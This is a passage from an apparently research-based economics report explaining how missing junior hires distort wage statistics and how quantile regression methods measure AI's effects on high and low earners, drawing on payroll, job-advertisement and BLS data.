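A graduate who never gets a first job has no wage, so wage studies leave her out. If firms fill fewer junior posts, average pay rises among those employed, even if no one gets a raise. Economists call this a composition effect because it comes from a change in the mix of workers.

Suppose an office employs ten people, who earn $30,000, $32,000, $40,000, $45,000, $50,000, $55,000, $60,000, $70,000, $80,000 and $100,000. The two lowest-paid leave, the firm does not replace them, and everyone else's pay stays the same. In the table, the lower quartile is the median wage of the lower-paid half, and the upper quartile is the median wage of the better-paid half.

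| | Ten workers | Eight workers | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest wage | $30,000 | $40,000 | +33% |
| Lower quartile | $40,000 | $47,500 | +19% |
| Median | $52,500 | $57,500 | +10% |
| Upper quartile | $70,000 | $75,000 | +7% |
| Highest wage | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Mean | $56,200 | $62,500 | +11% |

The distortion is largest at low quantiles and disappears at the top. The ratio of the upper to the lower wage quartile falls from 1.75 to 1.58, which looks like wage compression. Two low earners lost their jobs, but someone who saw only the wages would conclude that low earners gained most.

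How much the wage distribution hides also depends on whether a study ranks workers across the whole economy or within a firm or occupation. If one of the two takes a café job at $28,000, her low wage still appears in an economy-wide study but not in a study of her old firm or occupation. Economy-wide studies miss only people without jobs.

### Payroll records of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to show how many juniors are missing. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by Eloundou exposure score and counts the workers of each age in each fifth. It therefore compares occupations and ages, and does not rank workers by pay.

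Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. If those jobs had kept pace with the rest, there would be 110, so the shortfall is 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

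Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the same exposed occupations, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. The young workers' losses barely show in total employment, which grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth and 6 percent across the whole sample.

The gap comes from lower hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Most of the young people affected therefore never had the job, so they don't appear in the occupation's wage records.

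Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested whether the losses depend on how people use AI. Like Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, they separated conversations in which Claude did a task outright (automating use) from those in which it helped (complementary use). The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth for an occupation one standard deviation (a typical distance) above average on each measure. An asterisk marks estimates that differ clearly from zero.

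| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

With later usage data, the youngest workers lose 8.4 points and those aged 41 to 49 again gain 2.4. AI therefore looks like a substitute for the youngest workers where people use it to automate tasks, and a weak complement to workers in their forties where people use it for help. But occupations differ in many other ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, not as proof that AI caused the changes.

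The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. In a longer-running sample of firms, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes this gap, and adjusting for remote work reduces it slightly. Lambert and Schindler, using other data, reached a different conclusion about remote work. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halves the gap, to 9.1 points.

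Whether 17.9 or the adjusted estimate of 9.1 is better depends on why young graduates are struggling. If AI is replacing them because it supplies the codified knowledge that degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, and 17.9 is the better figure. If they are struggling for other reasons, such as the schooling they lost in the pandemic, 9.1 is better. The data cannot settle this, but AI exposure was also associated with falling employment among young people in occupations with few graduates, so education is not the whole explanation.

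ADP's clients do not represent the whole economy either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many cognitive workers, the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The result is therefore most reliable for private-sector office work, although the survey's estimate for those industries has a wide margin of error.

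A 19 percent shortfall of young workers can distort wage estimates. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If that also holds in exposed occupations, the shortfall removes about 2 percent of staff in those occupations. Suppose all the missing workers would have been the lowest paid, and log wages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a plausible spread. Then the 10th percentile would rise by about 5 percent, the median by about 1 percent and the 90th percentile by less than 1 percent, even if nobody got a raise. The true distortion is probably smaller, because some of the missing juniors would have earned more than older colleagues. But Azar and his co-authors estimated that the median wage of exposed jobs fell by about 5 percent, and at low quantiles this distortion could hide a real loss of that size.

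### Firms that adopt AI

ADP hides the names of its clients, so its records do not show which firms use AI. In their work on seniority-biased technological change, Hosseini and Lichtinger studied employers directly, using online profiles and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms up to March 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms, or 3.7 percent, had done so, but they account for 16 percent of the jobs in the data. "Junior" again refers to rank, not age.

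From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar result when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which rules out shocks that affect both groups equally. The losses were concentrated in highly exposed occupations. They were largest for juniors from mid-ranking universities and smaller for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

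As in the payroll data, firms mostly cut hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than if they had followed the same path as other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80 percent, but they measure it against 5.06 junior hires a quarter, which appears to be the average for all firms. Adopters are much larger and make about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their drop is probably closer to 25 percent.

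Juniors made up 41 percent of adopters' staff on average. If such a firm pays juniors $60,000 and seniors $120,000, cutting the number of juniors by 9 percent raises its average pay by about 1.4 percent. A study that ranks firms by AI adoption would therefore understate any fall in pay.

The junior jobs that remain have also changed. After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AI became less likely, relative to other firms, to list tasks that AI can do in advertisements for junior posts, but not in those for senior posts. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors were taking on senior tasks instead, although experiments suggest that AI helps juniors most. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports similar changes across 9.4 million US advertisements. From the third quarter of 2023, the average AI exposure of advertised jobs fell. About 52 percent of the fall came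 from firms advertising different jobs, and 39 percent from changes in the tasks listed for the same kinds of job. Comparing the pay of junior analysts in 2021 and 2025 may therefore mean comparing two different jobs.

Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, which is surprisingly soon because firms had barely started to use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior work and chose to hire fewer people then rather than dismiss them later. In that case, some of the lost hiring could return if AI turned out to do less than firms expected. But AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and the shortfall in the payroll data was still growing in June 2026.

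Adopters also differ from other firms in ways that no comparison can fully adjust for, including size and concentration in technology and professional services. Staff at some firms classed as non-adopters use chatbots on their own initiative, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

### The pay of juniors who remain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms have adjusted through hiring and hardly at all through base pay. After inflation, average base pay followed much the same path in more and less AI-exposed occupations at every age. This average could hide a fall in pay, because when firms hire fewer people, a larger share of their workers have longer service and higher pay. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at two groups.

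- People who stayed at the same firm had slightly slower pay growth in more exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages.
- Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. Among older new hires, it rose a little faster in exposed jobs.

Looking only at new hires' pay removes the effect of long service, but not the effect of firms becoming choosier. Suppose a firm used to hire two graduates a year, one at $50,000 and a stronger one at $60,000. If it now hires only the stronger one, at $57,000, average starting pay rises from $55,000 to $57,000, even though that graduate earns 5 percent less than she would have before.

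Software developers may be an example of a composition effect. After ChatGPT's release, average pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, while firms employed fewer of the younger group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut hiring mainly among lower-paid engineers, which would raise the group's average pay even if no individual's pay rose.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, company shares and tips. A bank that halved its analysts' bonuses would show no change in base pay. These extras are largest in well-paid jobs that are highly exposed to AI, so the evidence that pay is stable is weakest for high earners.

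The result conflicts with Azar and his co-authors' finding that junior starting wages fell. ADP records what firms pay, so its data are better evidence on base salaries than advertised or estimated wages, at least for ADP's clients. The two studies also define juniors differently, one by rank and the other by age, so they do not cover quite the same people.

Stable pay might not last. Employers rarely cut salaries, so they may respond to weaker demand by hiring less and let pay adjust over several years. Pay may instead be stable because AI is removing easy tasks from some junior jobs and hard tasks from others, and the opposite effects on pay roughly cancel out. Autor and Thompson's theory allows for this.

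### How researchers correct for missing workers

The simplest correction is to follow the same people over time. In the office example, this correctly shows no change in pay for the eight who stayed, but it leaves out the two who left and anyone the firm would have hired.

Researchers can also reweight the data to restore the original mix of workers. Suppose the four lowest-paid people in the office were juniors, and the two who remain earn $40,000 and $45,000. Counting each of them twice brings the median back to $52,500. The lower quartile is still too high, at $45,000 instead of $40,000, because the juniors who remain earned more than the ones who left. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics recorded in the data, such as rank, age or education.

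Another method is to add the missing workers back with an assumed wage. The median depends only on how many people earn less than it, so a researcher who assumes that both missing workers would have earned less than the median gets $52,500 whatever low wage she assigns them. The lower quartile is also correct if both would have been the lowest paid. But the missing workers did have the lowest wages in the office, so estimates of those wages are only as accurate as the assumed wage. In general, this method fails for quantiles below the share of workers who are missing.

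A more cautious researcher might assume nothing about what the missing two would have earned. The lower quartile would then have a wide range, from $40,000 if both belonged at the bottom to $50,000 if both belonged at the top.

All of these methods except the first require an estimate of how many people are missing. In the office, two are missing. For young workers in exposed occupations, the estimate depends on whether one adjusts for education, so uncertainty about employment makes wages at the bottom uncertain too.

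Measuring total earnings avoids some of these difficulties because people without a job count as earning zero. The office's wage bill falls 11 percent, from $562,000 to $500,000, while its mean wage rises 11 percent. Studies that report only the wages of employed people would miss this loss.

### What a missed first job may mean for later pay

Early jobs teach skills that raise later wages, and Hosseini and Lichtinger cite research finding that early-career earnings strongly influence lifetime income. If entry-level jobs disappear, some of the loss would therefore come years later, when people earn less than they otherwise would have. The first graduates after ChatGPT's release entered the job market about four years ago, so their later earnings are still unknown.

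In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) model firms with a fixed number of tasks, which juniors and seniors both do. Juniors learn by working, and some become seniors each year. These firms therefore need juniors both for today's output and to replace the seniors who leave.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. A firm has 400 tasks to complete each year. A junior completes one task a year and a senior completes two. Each year 20 percent of each group leaves, and one in eight of the remaining juniors becomes a senior. AI then makes everyone 25 percent more productive.

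| | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors hired that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 200 | 60 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 92 | 136 | 52 |
| Year 3 | 87 | 146 | 50 |
| Long run | 80 | 160 | 48 |

The firm eventually needs 20 percent fewer people at both levels. In the first year, however, it still has all its seniors, so it hires nobody and dismisses 20 juniors. A year later it is short of future seniors and hires almost as many graduates as it used to. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter the job market during the freeze a "lost cohort". When the change in productivity is large enough, hiring can swing up and down several times before it settles.

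In a version of the model where seniors and juniors do complementary work, seniors are scarce for a while after a hiring freeze and earn more. The few juniors hired during the freeze benefit from that scarcity when they become seniors, while juniors hired when jobs are plentiful can expect to earn less as seniors. Graduates shut out of the profession don't receive the higher pay.

Another possibility in the model is that AI mainly helps juniors learn faster. Firms then need fewer juniors to produce each senior, and the junior share of the workforce stays permanently smaller. This could benefit the juniors who are hired, because they reach senior pay sooner, but fewer people would be hired.

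The model probably overstates job losses because, in it, customers buy no more work when AI makes that work cheaper. If demand were highly elastic, the firm would have more than 400 tasks to do and might keep hiring. The model also leaves out any direct replacement of juniors by AI, which would increase their losses.

Missing a first job may also cost more than it used to if early experience in exposed occupations has become more valuable, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimated. Someone who spends those years outside the occupation loses the value of that experience as well as the salary. If she later works in a shop, her low wage is counted under retail in economy-wide data, and a study of her intended profession includes only the pay of people who got in.

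## How do quantile methods measure an effect at the top and at the bottom?

Even if no workers were missing from the wage data, an average could hide who gained from AI and who lost. Suppose five workers in unexposed jobs earn $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 an hour, and five workers in exposed jobs earn $16, $28, $40, $56 and $75.

| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
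| Unexposed | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $60 | $40 |
| Exposed | $16 | $28 | $40 | $56 | $75 | $43 |
| Gap | −$4 | −$2 | 0 | +$6 | +$15 | +$3 |

The exposed workers earn $3 more on average. But their lowest earner makes 20 percent less than the other group's lowest earner, and their highest earner makes 25 percent more than the other group's highest.

Quantile methods estimate the gap separately at each point of the wage distribution. For small groups like these, *Quantile methods* (Arellano, 2009) defines a quantile in the usual way, as the lowest wage such that at least the given share of workers earn that much or less. Among five wages, the 10th percentile is therefore the lowest, the 50th is the middle one and the 90th is the highest.

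The percentage gap at a given percentile is also the same whether wages are measured in dollars or in logarithms, which most wage studies use. The gap between averages can differ. The exposed group's mean wage is 7.5 percent higher, but the gap in mean log wages is only about 1 percent.

### How a lopsided penalty finds a quantile

An ordinary regression finds an average by choosing the guess with the smallest sum of squared errors. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, used a different penalty:

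ρ(u) = u · (τ − 1{u < 0})

u is a worker's actual wage minus the guess, and τ is the quantile written as a fraction, such as 0.75. The term 1{u < 0} equals 1 if the worker earns less than the guess and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.75, every dollar by which the guess is too low costs 75 cents, and every dollar by which it is too high costs 25 cents.

For the five unexposed workers, the total penalty is $30 for a guess of $40, $22.50 for a guess of $50, and $25 for a guess of $60. The best guess is $50, the 75th percentile.

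For any wage distribution, the best guess is the wage that a share τ of workers earn less than. Raising the guess by a dollar adds 1 − τ to the penalty for each worker below it and removes τ for each worker above it. If a share F of workers earn less than the guess, these changes balance when F · (1 − τ) = (1 − F) · τ, which simplifies to F = τ. Only the number of workers on each side matters, so the best guess would still be $50 if the highest earner made $600 an hour. With τ = 0.5, errors of the same size in either direction carry the same penalty, and the best guess is the median.

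Quantile regression replaces the single guess with a line, a + b · exposure, and chooses a and b to minimize the total penalty. If exposure is either 0 or 1, the best line passes through each group's own quantile, so b is the gap between the two quantiles. In the example, b is −$4 at the 10th percentile, 0 at the median and +$15 at the 90th. If exposure is a score between 0 and 1, b is the estimated gap between a fully exposed job and an unexposed one, assuming that the percentile changes linearly with exposure.

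### The top-paid clerk

Suppose an economy has five clerks, who earn $18, $20, $22, $25 and $32 an hour, and five lawyers, who earn $45, $60, $80, $100 and $150. The clerk who earns $32 is the best-paid clerk but ranks only sixth among all ten workers.

A conditional quantile ranks workers among people with the same measured characteristics. If a researcher adds occupation to a quantile regression, a clerk earning $32 an hour and a lawyer earning $150 both count as high earners. An unconditional quantile ranks everyone together, so the clerk is in the middle and the lawyer is near the top. Researchers need unconditional quantiles to study whether AI helps high earners in the whole economy, and quantiles conditional on occupation to study whether it helps the best-paid people in each job.

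An effect can have opposite signs at the top and bottom of the wage distribution. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, estimated the effect of union membership on the wages of 266,956 American men from 1983 to 1985. Their estimates are in log wages, so 0.1 is roughly 10 percent.

| Percentile | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | +0.288 | +0.195 |
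| 50th | +0.195 | +0.337 |
| 90th | +0.088 | −0.135 |

The conditional estimates compare men with the same education, experience, race and marital status. Unions narrowed pay gaps within these groups, so their effect on pay is smaller at the top, but it is positive at all three percentiles. Most men at the 90th percentile of their own group are, like the top clerk, well paid for their background but not high earners overall.

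The unconditional estimate at the 90th percentile concerns the wage that only one man in ten exceeded. Union members were less likely to exceed it than other men with the same characteristics. Firpo and colleagues found that union membership often went with lower pay among men with the most education and experience, who make up much of the top of the wage distribution.

The unconditional column suggests that more union members would lower high wages, but a researcher who had only the conditional column might conclude the opposite. It is easy to make the same mistake when studying AI.

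### The influence-function method

Firpo and his co-authors estimate unconditional effects by replacing each worker's wage with a new number, which they call the recentered influence function:

RIF = q + (τ − 1{wage ≤ q}) / f(q)

q is the wage at the chosen quantile for the whole sample, and f(q) is the density there, meaning the share of workers per dollar of pay around q. The number takes only two values, one for workers who earn more than q and one for everyone else. An influence function measures how much one observation moves a statistic, and adding q "recenters" it, so that the new numbers average out to q.

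Suppose the 90th percentile is $60 an hour, and 1 percent of workers earn within each one-dollar band near it. Each worker earning more than $60 is assigned the number 60 + 0.9/0.01 = 150, and everyone else is assigned 60 − 0.1/0.01 = 50. A tenth of workers have the higher number, so the average is 60, which equals the 90th percentile. The researcher then runs an ordinary regression of these numbers on exposure and any other characteristics.

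Suppose half of all workers are exposed, and 12 percent of exposed workers earn more than $60, compared with 8 percent of unexposed workers. The new numbers average 62 for exposed workers and 58 for unexposed workers, so the coefficient is $4.

The $4 coefficient describes how the 90th percentile of everyone's wages changes if the share of exposed workers grows, not how much more exposed high earners make. If the exposed share grows from 50 to 60 percent and each group's pay stays the same, the share of workers earning more than $60 rises from 10 to 10.4 percent. The 90th percentile then has to rise by about 40 cents, a tenth of $4, for only a tenth of workers to exceed it. For an exposure score, the coefficient describes the effect of a small increase in everybody's score.

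*Unconditional Quantile Partial Effects via Conditional Quantile Regression* (2023) expresses the unconditional effect at $60 as the average conditional effect among people who earn about $60. Those people might include the best-paid clerks as well as lawyers with typical pay for their profession, so the estimate can mix AI's effect at the top of one occupation with its effect in the middle of another.

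The method assumes that pay at each level of exposure stays the same when more people become exposed. This is a strong assumption for AI, because a tool that everyone in an occupation has can lower the price of the work, as in the tax-return example. The coefficient is therefore most reliable when the change in exposure is small, which may not be the case with AI.

The method also assumes that newly exposed workers have the same wage distribution as those already exposed. This assumption can fail when people choose their own exposure, for instance if ambitious workers adopt chatbots first. *Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary Treatment* (2020) shows how the estimate then becomes biased.

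### Positions and people

The gap at a given percentile is a quantile treatment effect, which *Network and Panel Quantile Effects Via Distribution Regression* (2018) defines as the difference between two quantile functions, one with the treatment and one without. It compares two distributions without tracking individuals from one to the other, so the −$4 gap at the bottom in the ten-worker example doesn't show that anyone lost $4.

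Suppose the five exposed workers would have earned $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 without AI. The table shows two ways they could have ended up with their actual wages.

| Wage without AI | Wage with AI, same ranks | Gain | Wage with AI, ranks reversed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $16 | −$4 | $75 | +$55 |
| $30 | $28 | −$2 | $56 | +$26 |
| $40 | $40 | 0 | $40 | 0 |
| $50 | $56 | +$6 | $28 | −$22 |
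| $60 | $75 | +$15 | $16 | −$44 |

Every quantile method gives the same answer in both cases because the final wages are the same. The gaps equal individual gains only if each worker keeps the same rank, an assumption called rank invariance. If ranks reverse, the lowest earner gains $55, so a researcher who reported that AI had hurt low earners would be wrong.

Nobody can test rank invariance directly, because nobody can observe the same worker with and without AI at the same time. Ranks in quality of work do seem to change. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, people's grades on the first task predicted their grades on the second less well when they used ChatGPT for the second. Pay ranks probably change much more slowly, because salaries depend on years of history with an employer. I expect ranks within an occupation to roughly hold over a few years, but I would not rely on that over a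 career.

Quantile effects are still useful without rank invariance. If the 10th percentile of pay falls and the 90th rises, pay has become more unequal, regardless of which workers are now at each percentile.

### One exposure score for a whole occupation

In most AI studies, every paralegal has the same exposure score. This causes a problem for ordinary quantile regression, because an occupation's pay also moves for reasons unrelated to AI.

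Suppose two occupations have the same exposure, and in a normal year the five workers in each earn $30, $40, $50, $60 and $70. This year everyone in one occupation earns $20 less because of a slump, and everyone in the other earns $20 more because of a boom. In both, the best-paid worker still earns $40 more than the worst-paid, and the average of the two 90th percentiles is still $70. But if a researcher pools all ten workers, the 10th percentile is $10 and the 90th is $80. If less exposed occupations had smaller slumps and booms, the regression would count this extra spread as an effect of AI.

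Random shocks like these are harmless in a study of averages, because they cancel out. In a pooled quantile regression they don't, even if they are unrelated to exposure. Chetverikov, Larsen and Palmer (2016), in *IV Quantile Regression for Group-Level Treatments*, solve this in two steps:

1. Compute the chosen wage quantile separately within each group, which here means each occupation.
2. Run an ordinary regression of those quantiles on exposure, with one row per occupation.

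In the example, the first step gives 90th percentiles of $50 and $90. The second step averages them, which cancels out the boom and the slump. In simulations with this kind of shock, Chetverikov and colleagues found that their method's bias shrank quickly as groups got larger, while that of ordinary quantile regression did not.

To also compare workers with the same education, researchers run a quantile regression within each occupation in the first step and keep its constant term. They can instead keep the coefficient on education to test whether AI changes what a degree is worth at the top of an occupation.

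Chetverikov and his co-authors applied their method to Chinese imports, which varied between local areas much as exposure to AI varies between occupations. Earlier work had found that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker cut an area's average weekly wage by about 0.8 percent. Chetverikov and his co-authors replaced each area's average wage with 19 of its percentiles. They found that the wage loss was about twice the average loss in the bottom third of local earners, and a third smaller than the average loss from the 35th percentile upwards.

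Changes in local demand can also raise an area's imports, so they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to predict each US area's imports, which removes that influence. Exposure scores based on what AI can do have a similar advantage over records of who uses it, because a firm's circumstances don't affect them. But the scores can't remove the effect of interest rates if rate rises hit the same occupations.

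Chen (2022), in *Quantile Regression with Group-level Treatments*, criticises the grouped model as too restrictive because the effect of a group's treatment can vary only with individuals' unobserved characteristics. Under this model, a given amount of AI exposure has the same effect on the best-paid tenth of lawyers as on the best-paid tenth of clerks. Most of the theories described earlier predict different effects. A partial remedy is to run the second step separately for low-paid and high-paid occupations.

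A newer approach treats each group's entire wage distribution as a single outcome. *IV regression with distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) shows that the grouped method is a special case of this approach when the model includes no individual characteristics. The newer approach can also correct impossible results that can arise from estimating each percentile separately, such as a predicted 25th percentile above the predicted median.

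### A before-and-after design with official wage percentiles

The grouped method needs only each occupation's percentiles, so a researcher can use it without any data on individuals. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentile wage of about 830 occupations every year. For each percentile p, the regression would be:

log wage(o, t, p) = a(o, p) + b(t, p) + β(p) · (exposure(o) × after(t))

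a is the usual level of that percentile in occupation o, and b is its general movement in year t. β is the change associated with exposure after ChatGPT's release. The researcher estimates the equation five times, once for each percentile.

Here is an invented example with two occupations, whose exposure scores are 0.1 and 0.7.

| Percentile | Less exposed occupation | More exposed occupation | Difference in growth |
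|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $15.00 → $16.50 (+10%) | $20.00 → $21.00 (+5%) | −5 points |
| 50th | $20.00 → $22.00 (+10%) | $35.00 → $37.80 (+8%) | −2 points |
| 90th | $30.00 → $33.00 (+10%) | $60.00 → $67.20 (+12%) | +2 points |

The exposure scores differ by 0.6, so moving from no exposure to full exposure is associated with about 8 points less growth at the 10th percentile, 3 points less at the median and 3 points more at the 90th. With real data, the regression fits a line through all the occupations.

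The comparison assumes that pay at each percentile would have grown at the same rate in both occupations without AI, which is more demanding than the usual assumption about averages. If top programmers' pay was already rising faster than other programmers' pay before 2022, the estimated effect of AI would include the continuing trend. Researchers can look for such trends in earlier years.

"Top" in this design means the top of an occupation. Averaging the results across occupations doesn't give the effect on high earners across the economy, because the average of occupations' percentiles generally differs from the percentile for all workers. In the small economy of clerks and lawyers, the average of the two occupations' medians is $51, but the median of all ten workers is $32. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentile Wages* warns against averaging percentiles for this reason.

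The same page shows that in May 2024 the United States had 917,460 human resources specialists and 410 farm labor contractors. A regression that counts each occupation once gives the two occupations equal influence, so most researchers would weight by employment.

### What the official percentiles can and can't show

These statistics are poorly suited to detecting sudden changes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of the survey, collected from November 2022 to May 2025. Employers report wages for the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so the oldest round dates from less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The May 2025 estimates therefore still include some data from before the release, and the May 2023 estimates are based almost entirely on such data.

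The BLS updates older wages using one growth rate for each of 22 broad occupational groups, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*. Lawyers and paralegals are in the same group, so if AI raised lawyers' pay and held down paralegals', the update would apply a growth rate somewhere in between to the older wages of both. The update also raises high and low wages within an occupation by the same percentage. Both features make the differences that a study of AI's effects is meant to measure look smaller than they are.

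The BLS also changed its methods shortly before ChatGPT appeared. It adopted a new statistical model with the May 2021 estimates, and with the May 2022 estimates it began using exact wages from private employers where they were available, instead of sorting all of them into 12 pay bands. The year term b removes the effect of these changes if they moved every occupation's percentiles equally, but if they moved the percentiles of well-paid occupations more, some of the movement could look like an effect of exposure. The BLS's *OEWS MB3 Estimates* has figures for 2015 to 2020 under the new model, which gives researchers a longer and more consistent "before" period.

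The BLS acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that pooling three years of data limits comparisons over time. California's labour agency, the EDD, goes further in *OEWS Wages*, saying that such comparisons are "not encouraged". I think the design is still worth running, because few other sources cover the whole wage distribution of so many occupations. But a finding of no effect would be weak evidence that AI had none.

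The survey also can't measure very high wages precisely. Its highest pay band starts at $115 an hour, or $239,200 a year, and the BLS doesn't publish percentiles above that limit. If the records in the ten-worker example stopped at $60, the exposed worker on $75 would appear to earn $60. The gap at the top would be 0 instead of +$15, and the average gap would be 0 instead of +$3, but the gaps at the other four positions would still be right. Quantiles below the limit therefore stay accurate when the average doesn't, but this doesn't help with the 90th percentile of surgeons or chief executives, which is above the limit.

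Dropping occupations with missing 90th percentiles removes many of the best-paid professionals from the 90th-percentile regression but not from the median regression, so the two estimates describe different sets of occupations. A safer approach is to use only occupations that have all five percentiles in every year and to state that the results exclude the very top.

The survey also excludes overtime pay and year-end bonuses that don't depend on output, and it doesn't cover the self-employed or partners in unincorporated firms. If a law firm's partners keep the gains from AI as profit, the wage percentiles for lawyers won't include those gains. Every percentile can also rise because firms hire fewer low-paid workers, as in the office where two juniors left.

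### Fixed effects can change who counts as a high earner

A fixed effect is a separate constant for each occupation, firm or person, which removes the influence of traits that don't change. Adding one to a study of averages changes which workers a researcher compares, and adding one to a quantile regression also changes what "high earner" means.

If a researcher adds a constant for each person, a worker's quantile depends on how their pay compares with their own usual pay. A clerk who normally earns $35,000 but gets $42,000 in a year with a lot of overtime is then at a high quantile. A programmer who earns $200,000 every year is in the middle.

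| Method | Who is at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|
| Quantile regression on exposure alone | Someone with high pay among all workers with the same exposure |
| Quantile regression with occupation effects | Someone with high pay for their occupation |
| Quantile regression with person effects | Someone having a very good year by their own standards |
| Influence-function regression, with or without fixed effects | Someone with high pay in the whole sample |
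| Grouped method with occupation and year effects | Someone with high pay for their occupation |

The influence-function method avoids the problem because it computes q from everyone's wages before the regression, so fixed effects change only the comparison. The grouped method ranks workers within their occupation in its first step, so the fixed effects in its second step only subtract the occupation's usual 90th percentile.

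AI studies that include occupation effects also need data from more than one period. Everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, so with a single period the occupation's constant absorbs the effect of exposure. *Minimum Distance Estimation of Quantile Panel Data Models* (2025) develops quantile versions of the standard methods for multi-period data, both for comparing a group with itself over time and for comparing groups with each other.

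### Standard errors

A data set of five million workers in 830 occupations has at most 830 different exposure scores. Workers in the same occupation also share its booms and slumps. A regression that treats the workers as five million independent observations will give a margin of error that is far too small.

The second step of the grouped method has one row per occupation in each year, which makes the true number of comparisons clear. Chetverikov and his co-authors proved that ordinary robust standard errors are valid in that step, even though the percentiles are estimated. Since an occupation appears in several years, the errors should be clustered by occupation, which allows its rows to be related. Programmers and software testers may share the same slump, so a cautious researcher might also cluster by broad occupational group, although 22 groups are few for this purpose.

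Each group has to be large. A sample average is right on average even with five people, but a sample quantile generally isn't. If pay in an occupation is spread evenly between $10 and $110 an hour, the true 90th percentile is $100, but the highest wage among five randomly chosen workers averages about $93. Small samples therefore understate the spread of pay. In the study of Chinese imports, the smallest group had 543 people. The BLS publishes error estimates for each occupation's average wage but not for its percentiles, so users can't easily tell which 90th percentiles are unreliable.

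The weak point of the influence-function method is that it divides by the density f(q). Few people earn close to the 95th percentile, so f(q) is small and uncertain there, and the coefficient can swing widely. Firpo and his co-authors point out that testing whether the effect is zero is easier, because the test depends only on whether exposed workers are more likely to earn above q and doesn't require the density.

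Researchers who test many percentiles are also more likely to find an effect by chance. With five independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. Neighbouring percentiles tend to move together, so the real figure is between 5 and 23 percent. Chetverikov and his co-authors provide wider confidence bands that cover the whole range of percentiles at once.

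A claim that AI affects high and low earners differently requires a test of the difference between the two estimates. Suppose the estimate is −4 percent at the 10th percentile and −2 percent at the 90th, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The difference is 2 points, and its standard error is about 2.1 if the estimates are independent. The data are therefore consistent with equal losses at the top and the bottom, even though only the estimate at the 10th percentile differs clearly from zero.

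## What have quantile studies of AI and wages found, and how far can they be trusted?

Few economists have applied quantile methods to AI, and their results disagree. The extra pay linked to AI is largest for high earners in Colombia, largest for those a little below the middle in India, and smallest for middle earners in Italy. All three studies measure how much more some jobs pay than others, not how pay changed once people began using generative AI, and those gaps may be far older than ChatGPT. The strongest quantile study of a technology that changed pay covers the automation of routine work between 1980 and 2016.

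### Colombia: a premium without a measure of AI use

*Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) separates cognitive skills that AI replaces, such as data processing, from "augmentable" ones that AI makes more productive, such as judgement. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 100 for how much AI could help a person do them. The paper averages these ratings to give each of about 440 Colombian occupations an augmentability score.

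The regression then tests whether augmentable work pays a larger premium where AI adoption is high:

log pay = β · (augmentability × adoption) + the separate effects of each + education, experience and other characteristics

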